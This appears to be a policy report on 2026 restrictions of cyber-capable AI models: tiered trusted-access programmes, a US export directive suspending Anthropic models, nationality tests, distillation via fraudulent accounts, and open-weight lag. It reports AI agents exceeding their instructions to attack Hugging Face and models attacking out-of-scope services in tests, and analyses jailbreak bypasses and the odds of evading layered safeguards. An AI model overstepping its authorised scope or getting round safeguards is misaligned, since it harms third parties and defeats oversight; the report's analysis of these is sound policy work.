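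Independent researchers can now apply for a Mythos model through Defense Access, which removes one of the strongest objections to Glasswing. Defense Access also covers the kind of analysis that Hugging Face needed after the July attack. But Anthropic warns that the safeguards may still block some permitted work. It aims to finish reviews for Red Team Access in two weeks, but they were taking longer because of high demand.

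### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and has generally admitted users more broadly than Glasswing did. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but access should grow with trust and validation. It names organisations including Bank of America, Cisco and Cloudflare. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing.

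In August, OpenAI divided the programme, now part of its Daybreak security products, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer restrictions. Daybreak Red, for people whose jobs include vulnerability research or penetration testing, adds models trained for security work.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a large difference between the tiers in how often models completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits.

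| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue turned off the automated screening around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused nearly all these requests itself. This helps in interpreting Saebo and colleagues' finding that developers' filters produced almost all the refusals in their tests, because those tests couldn't show whether the model would also have refused a request that a filter blocked first. OpenAI chose requests at the offensive end of security work, so the table doesn't show how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

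Individuals who apply for Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Persona, an identity-verification company, checks their government ID and runs other identity checks, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. OpenAI announced that individual members would need a hardware key from 1 September, but its later rules gave existing users until 1 October. A login credential saved on a phone doesn't count as a hardware key. Members who turn off the required account security can lose their access and must verify their identity again to regain it.

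The checks can produce errors. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after finding a technical error in its verification process, and asked those users to reapply. Its support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant who fails may never learn why.

Participants may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell the access or build it into products for customers. The reduced refusals are off by default, so approved users have to turn them on for work that needs them. OpenAI says a commercial contract can't guarantee approval.

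### Access to Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI restricts its strongest models more tightly. These are the rules as of late November 2026:

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, except within an organisation approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
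| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Available |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Separate approval needed |

Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. A researcher who works alone can therefore usually use Astra only with the same safeguards as the general public. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so a user can end up with less than the public level of access without applying for anything.

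GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the tightest controls. OpenAI rates both it and Astra Critical, and offered GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group of Red customers. By default, their API requests must come from networks approved in advance, so a stolen credential is of little use outside those networks. Riley reports that in an early project on the Firefox browser, the model found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them.

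Verifying a user's identity does not prevent an agent from going beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI tested this by giving the model a hard task surrounded by easily compromised services that it was not supposed to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked them in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. The improvement is large, but the test has the same limitation as OpenAI's earlier simulation with Astra, because OpenAI based both on the Hugging Face incident.

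### The price in privacy

Applicants submit identity documents and often information about their employer and colleagues. They may also have to let the developer keep a record of their work. Many businesses prefer *zero data retention*, meaning the developer doesn't store their requests and answers. Anthropic requires retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program except organisations with an exemption. It also introduced 30-day retention for Fable 5, so the public gives up some privacy too.

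Anthropic says it needs the data to monitor and reduce misuse. A stored record can reveal an attack spread over many requests, such as fifty questions about one hospital's network. It also lets staff investigate an automated warning before they ban somebody. Anthropic requires this kind of human review by default. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service doesn't yet support human review, so only organisations with an exemption can use the programme there.

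The privacy risk is unusually high for security teams, because their requests may contain private code and descriptions of unfixed flaws. Anyone who broke into a developer's records could find a list of ways into its customers' systems. The commentary by claudenews describes the arrangement as accepting surveillance in exchange for safe access, and leaves open whether the exchange is worthwhile. That depends on how much misuse the records reveal that automatic blocking would have missed, which outsiders can't judge unless developers publish that information.

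Developers are trying to reduce the conflict. Axios reports that Anthropic's September release included business safeguards that the company says can protect privacy as well as zero retention does while still letting it police misuse. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI treats retention separately from Daybreak membership. A customer with zero retention can use GPT-6 Cyber, but must first set up an additional system, Private Safety Processing.

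### Google's programme and how the schemes compare

Google has similar restrictions but has been less open about how it chooses users. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws, would go only to governments and trusted partners in a limited pilot. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria.

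The Fairwind Program followed on 2 September. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that it offered early access to a newer cyber model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders the program prioritizes, and Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* adds selected cloud customers and security partners. At the end of September, Google gave vetted defenders first access to its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon.

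| Programme | Who qualifies | What the developer checks | What it unlocks | What the developer monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations doing security work | Identity, purpose, account security | Defensive work with Mythos and other models | Stored requests and automated warnings, with exemptions |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that do offensive testing | Also evidence of past work and stricter security | Penetration testing and exploit development | As above |
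| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Also authority to test, in a review with the US government | The highest-risk authorised testing | As above |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations doing defensive work | Identity and purpose; hardware key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models | Signs of misuse; retention set separately |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Organisation, purpose and security capabilities | Cyber models and fewer refusals on Astra | As above |
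| Google, Fairwind | Governments, critical services, selected customers and partners | Google selects trusted partners | Early access to advanced Gemini models | – |

Anthropic's scheme is the most specific about the evidence required, which makes decisions easier to predict and challenge. It also favours applicants with paperwork. OpenAI's rules cover securing an individual's account in more detail than what makes someone trustworthy. Each of the three companies makes the final decision about access to its own model, except that the US government takes part in reviewing Specialized Access.

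Access can also depend on where an applicant lives. OpenAI says that Daybreak isn't available in every region, and that its current verification and eligibility requirements don't allow it to approve accounts in the excluded places. Anthropic's rules for the Cyber Verification Program don't list nationality as a condition, but a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), reports that Mythos 5.1 was open only to some verified American organisations until the October change.

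## Restricting access by nationality and location

Anthropic and OpenAI admit people to their trusted access programmes largely by examining individual applicants. Governments and developers also restrict access by country, which takes less work because nobody has to look into each person's job or record. The effect of a country rule depends heavily on how it links a person to a country, such as by nationality or location.

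### Four tests that give different answers

A rule can restrict access based on the user's location, the user's citizenship, who controls the company the user works for, or whether a country is friendly with the government that makes the rule.

The table shows how four users, including a Canadian engineer who works in Texas for an American software company, would fare if each test were applied alone.

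| User | In the US? | US citizen? | Employer under US control? | Citizen of the US or an ally? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian at an American company in Texas | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same Canadian after a Chinese company buys her employer | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese citizen at an American company in Texas | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| American at an American company's office in Brazil | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

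The engineer fails only the citizenship test. If a Chinese company buys her employer, she also fails the ownership test, even though her work and location haven't changed.

The alliance test classifies countries rather than people, so a government has to combine it with one of the other tests. The table pairs it with citizenship, but a rule could equally depend on whether the user is in an allied country.

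The tests also differ in how easily a developer can apply them. A developer can estimate a user's location from the internet connection and billing address, but can't determine citizenship from either. Checking ownership requires tracing a company's shareholders, which is feasible for large business customers but does not apply to individuals who sign up with a personal card.

None of the four tests is good evidence of what an individual intends, and the argument for deciding access by user requires such evidence (premise 3). An American ransomware criminal in Ohio would pass all four. The tests make more sense as a defence against foreign states, which can put pressure on companies and people within their reach.

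### Developers' own rules

Developers were restricting access by location well before June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China or Russia.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its location restrictions to companies controlled by owners in places it doesn't serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in such places. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services.

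A firm in Singapore that is 60% owned by a Chinese company can't use Claude, even if every employee is Singaporean, but a Chinese citizen who works for a British firm in London can. This fits Anthropic's reasoning, since its concern is a government's power over a company rather than the nationality of the company's staff.

US controls on advanced chips work similarly. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance that the US Commerce Department issued on 31 May 2026. Sellers need a licence to supply these chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China), and to those companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Less than two weeks later, the department restricted access to an AI model by citizenship.

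### The voluntary order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a voluntary process with three parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", using classified tests.
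2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

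Under one clause of the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accordingly describes the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. But the clause limits only that section, and another clause preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used those powers ten days later.

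### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

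Formally, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving these people access. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) uses "foreign person" instead of "foreign national". US export regulations don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so by that definition the Canadian engineer in Texas would have kept her right to use Fable 5 if she had a green card.

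Anthropic turned off both models for all customers because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Older models, such as Opus 4.8, remained available.

Even a passport check at login would not have been enough, because many people use Claude through software that their employer has connected to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's analysis, says that a company could break such a rule if a foreign employee used an internal tool that passed requests on to the model. Every business customer would have had to check its own staff and tools. The firm calls the directive the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

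### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood the concern to be the bypass that Amazon researchers had reported.

Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave a fuller account to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing such risks.

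According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the June changes and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government but doesn't contradict Kessler, because even the best available safeguards can leave too much risk if the model is dangerous enough.

Anthropic complied but objected that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. It opposed recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people for this reason, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. The company also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

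Anthropic expects every developer's safeguards to have narrow weaknesses, so its point about consistency is convincing. But it also thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and a government could reasonably treat a small bypass as a warning of a larger one.

The government's case is weaker on the remedy, a ban on access by foreign nationals. If a bypass makes Fable 5 dangerous, American criminals can use it too, and the ban does not restrict their access. The ban fits better with a concern about foreign intelligence services, which is behind one of the legal provisions the letter cited. Even then, a rule aimed at a few hostile states would not obviously need to cover citizens of allies such as Canada.

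### Partial permission and withdrawal

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter on 26 June. It let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. For these organisations, the government had replaced the citizenship test with a list of names, so their Canadian employees, for example, could use the model.

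The letter did not cover Fable 5, so for a few days selected organisations were again using the version with fewer safeguards while no one could use the heavily restricted version.

The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to three conditions in Lutnick's letter: to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed.

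Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

- It will give government evaluators early access to models that advance national-security capabilities, along with their safeguards, before a broad release.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for frontier developers.

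The controls lasted 18 days, but these promises also cover models that did not exist yet. Anthropic still had to coordinate with the government to restore Mythos 5 access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, many of them foreign. This may be why S&P Global says the restriction was only partially reversed, although Anthropic and Sobhan report that the controls were lifted.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, because neither companies nor governments had an agreed standard for when to act. Its draft scores a jailbreak on four things:

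- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can find it

The first is a form of marginal uplift, so a bypass that only reproduces what free models can do would score low. A scale like this would give both sides something specific to argue about, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable. It is also being written by companies whose products it will be used to judge.

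### Whether the law allowed it

BIS can send a company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports need a licence. Kessler told the committee that these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Those departments did not review the Anthropic letter.

According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

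The letter stretched these powers. It appeared to treat the AI model itself as a controlled item. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had covered only model weights (the parameters), and the government never enforced it. Under the 2018 act, "technology" means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a blueprint for an engine. The letter did not identify any item that someone would need Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to develop, produce or use.

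The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, only text crosses the border, not the model's parameters. BIS had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if the provider doesn't hand over the source code or the underlying technology. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out.

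US law treats some events inside the country as exports. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a Canadian employee there, this is a "deemed export" to Canada. But the rule applies only when the employee receives controlled technology, and it doesn't settle whether a chatbot's answers count as controlled technology.

Finally, the letter required a licence for every foreign person under a provision about military intelligence services in particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the government a factual basis for concern about those services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

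There is a good practical argument for controlling remote use. A user can get nearly all the benefit of a model without its parameters, so a rule that covered only the parameters would miss how most people use AI. This is a reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that the law already covers remote use. An agency can revise its interpretations, but three published opinions to the contrary would have made the government's position hard to defend in court.

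### The bill and the lawsuit

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority by extending export controls to a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. Mayer Brown argues that such a bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had this power. This is at most weak evidence that BIS lacks the power, because legislators sometimes write bills to confirm a power that an agency arguably has.

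The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Lobby's legislative tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists the bill as pending in the Senate after referral to the Banking Committee. In December 2025, Senator David McCormick had introduced a Senate version, which went to the same committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*.

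The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support on 3 December 2026 for adding several bills on chip sales to China to the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It isn't clear whether the Remote Access Security Act is among them. Even if it became law, BIS would still have to show that an AI model is an item under its jurisdiction, because the bill covers access to controlled items, not what counts as one.

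A lawsuit filed on 23 June could have answered some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act.

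Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers as saying that every company building on American AI faces the same threat until policymakers set clear rules. The case ended without a ruling on whether the June letter was lawful, so the department could try the same argument again.

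### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government limited access to OpenAI's next model without issuing a directive. On 26 June, the day of the second Anthropic letter, OpenAI announced that it had shown GPT-5.6 to the government before launch. It said that, at the government's request, it would release the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public.

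This restriction limited access to named partners, as Glasswing did, so OpenAI did not have to determine the nationality of millions of users. It was much less disruptive than the Anthropic order because it came before the launch, when no customers depended on the model yet.

The process is legally voluntary, but a developer that declines has reason to expect consequences. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government forced a competitor to shut down its newest models. At the July hearing, a congressman questioned whether the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the path in the June order.

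Several committee members objected to this approach. Pramila Jayapal saw a risk of ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks criticised sending private letters to single companies instead of making public rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but that the framework, the thresholds and the list of trusted partners would not be public. The Next Web adds that the tests and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not.

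Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them. Withholding the unclassified framework is harder to justify, because a small developer that wasn't at the meeting can't easily tell whether its next model will qualify, or what the government will expect if it does.

### The rules in December 2026

As of December 2026, no published US rule bars foreign nationals from using a commercial AI model, apart from general sanctions on countries such as North Korea. The Canadian engineer in Texas can use the public version of Fable 5.2, and her employer can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programme.

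The government still relies on cooperation in dealing with new models. On 29 September, the White House announced an accord with AI companies. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

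The binding rules are about chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Its ownership test covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country.

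Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre already above the threshold has 90 days to get a licence to keep serving these customers.

The regulation avoids the main legal weakness of the June letter. BIS attached the licence to the chips, physical goods it has long controlled, so it did not have to argue that using a computer remotely is an export. If a data centre later changes its customers, the change can count as a new transfer of the chips under the regulation.

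The same regulation requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them to a banned user. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The requirement therefore depends on both the destination and the recipient's ownership, and it applies even to Thailand, a US treaty ally.

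The November regulation formally loosened the rules for AI models themselves by rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and removing the export classification for model weights. A Chinese company that wants to rent a thousand advanced chips abroad now faces restrictions under US law, but the main obstacle to its using Claude is Anthropic's own ownership rule, which Anthropic could change at any time.

The Commerce Department could also act again without issuing a new rule. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the June controls. Is-informed letters are private, and the public learned of the first one because Anthropic announced it.

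## Whether restrictions keep the capability from attackers

Checks on identity, nationality and location are useful only if they keep enough attackers from the capability for long enough to matter (premise 4). They can fail if people the developer meant to exclude gain access, if someone bypasses the safeguards on the public version, or if attackers use another model. Developers can make unauthorised access and bypasses harder, but they cannot control what other companies release.

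### Unauthorised users

An unauthorised group got access to Claude Mythos Preview about as early as the defenders in Project Glasswing did. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced the model, that the group had been using it continuously since its release and still had access. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. If the group had been criminals, Glasswing would have given defenders no head start over them.

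A more alarming claim has much weaker evidence. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the government imposed the June controls partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. The claim comes from one unnamed source, and it is unclear which organisation was involved. Anthropic says the White House did not mention Chinese access in their discussions of the controls. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that a foreign state obtained the model, though a state that did would try to hide it.

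There is much better evidence about ordinary accounts used from countries that developers don't serve. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Their aim was distillation (training their own models on Claude's answers), not cyberattacks.

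There is also a rapidly growing retail market in which brokers resell Claude access to Chinese users, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a visit to a Beijing office building with roughly 30 tenants, where one occupant said that six of them sold access to Claude.

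Anthropic detected the three campaigns. It attributed each to a particular company with high confidence, and traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But the companies had already collected millions of answers before Anthropic caught them, and Anthropic can count only the accounts it found. It responded by tightening verification for some kinds of account and sharing information with other developers. In September it alleged that Chinese companies had again used thousands of fraudulent accounts, this time to pass customers' questions to Claude and present the answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

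Location rules therefore fail to keep many people out, but this matters less for cyberattacks than one might expect from the numbers. Someone who buys an ordinary Claude account from a broker gets the public model, not Mythos, and still has to get past the public model's safeguards to get offensive help.

More worryingly, distillation could help a Chinese company build a capable open-weight model sooner. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve its Kimi K3 model. The Decoder suggests that Fable's classifiers may have limited the damage. They block advanced offensive requests, so the copied answers would contain few examples of offensive work, which could explain why Kimi K3 was strong on general benchmarks but weak at writing exploits. This is plausible but untested,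 and any such effect didn't last long, since a later Kimi model did much better in attacks on simulated networks.

### Bypassing the public safeguards

A jailbreak of Fable is more serious the more of Mythos's ability it unlocks. A narrow jailbreak might get Fable to perform one blocked task and leave the attacker to do the rest, while a universal one could make Fable nearly as useful to an attacker as Mythos. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

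Developers publish few figures on how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks, and the figures measure different things. Anthropic's rate of more than 99% applies only to the technique in the Amazon report. OpenAI's figures cover a set of cyber jailbreaks, against which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new ways of training the model to refuse. Its figures appear to leave out the added protection from classifiers and account monitoring. If so, they understate how well the complete system works against those jailbreaks.

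We can also learn little from them about a persistent attacker. Suppose every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model. Ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. If a classifier independently stopped nine in ten of the requests the model let through, the chance per attempt would fall to 0.85%, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall to 8%. Real layers are not independent, because a request disguised well enough to get past the model may get past the classifier too. Even so, more attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed, so it matters how quickly a developer notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

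Outside opinion on Fable 5's safeguards is divided, and most of it is second-hand. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) viewed the safeguards favourably, according to Anthropic. Albergotti reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of calling the bypass a minor risk and refusing to fix it. Anthropic did block the technique before the government lifted the controls. Everyone agrees that the bypass worked, so the dispute is mainly about how serious it was.

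The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies is meant for disputes like this. Anthropic describes what would earn a low or high score on each of its four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It helps only with narrow targets | It works for several targets or techniques |
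| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is well known and available online |

Of the four scores, capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets from a jailbreak, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon it is likely to harm other people. The June draft doesn't explain how to combine them. A jailbreak that anyone can find online but that gives attackers nothing new would score high on discoverability and low on capability gain. It should probably get a low overall rating, but a simple average might rate it higher.

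Anthropic argues that the Amazon bypass was minor, mostly on the grounds that it added little to what attackers could already do. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including Kimi K2.7 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce Fable 5's demonstration of how to exploit one of them. For those vulnerabilities, then, the bypass gave an attacker no more help than Kimi K2.7, which is free to download.

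That is good evidence that what the researchers obtained was not very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have revealed more to someone who kept using it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but doesn't describe how it set up the comparison. The setup matters because a model can find a flaw much more easily if the request points it to the right part of the program.

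The result also weakens the case for Anthropic's wide safety margin. If a free model can do a task as well as Fable 5, blocking Fable 5 from doing it does little to stop attackers, except by making it harder to reach the dangerous tasks with a jailbreak.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI estimates the lag of open-weight models by finding the closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases. In July 2026 it did this with 70 short tasks, giving each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The gap was wider on AISI's simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

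AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 later in July, with mixed results. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading US models, and reached the highest stage on none of the 41 flaws, while the US models reached it on 20. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview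 became the first model to do so.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came much closer. Moonshot released it in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on new ranges with stronger security measures. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. These differences are too small to show that Kimi is better, but the results make it hard to argue that Mythos 5 is far ahead.

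Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. On this measure, its restrictions kept that level of ability from becoming generally available for about five months. The first Glasswing partners had more time, because they had been using Mythos Preview since April.

Some abilities are still available only in closed models. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into. Martin quotes a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the abilities of today's most advanced closed models are "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027".

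Other estimates vary with what they measure:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber tests | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | Up to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on new networks | About 5 months |
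| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

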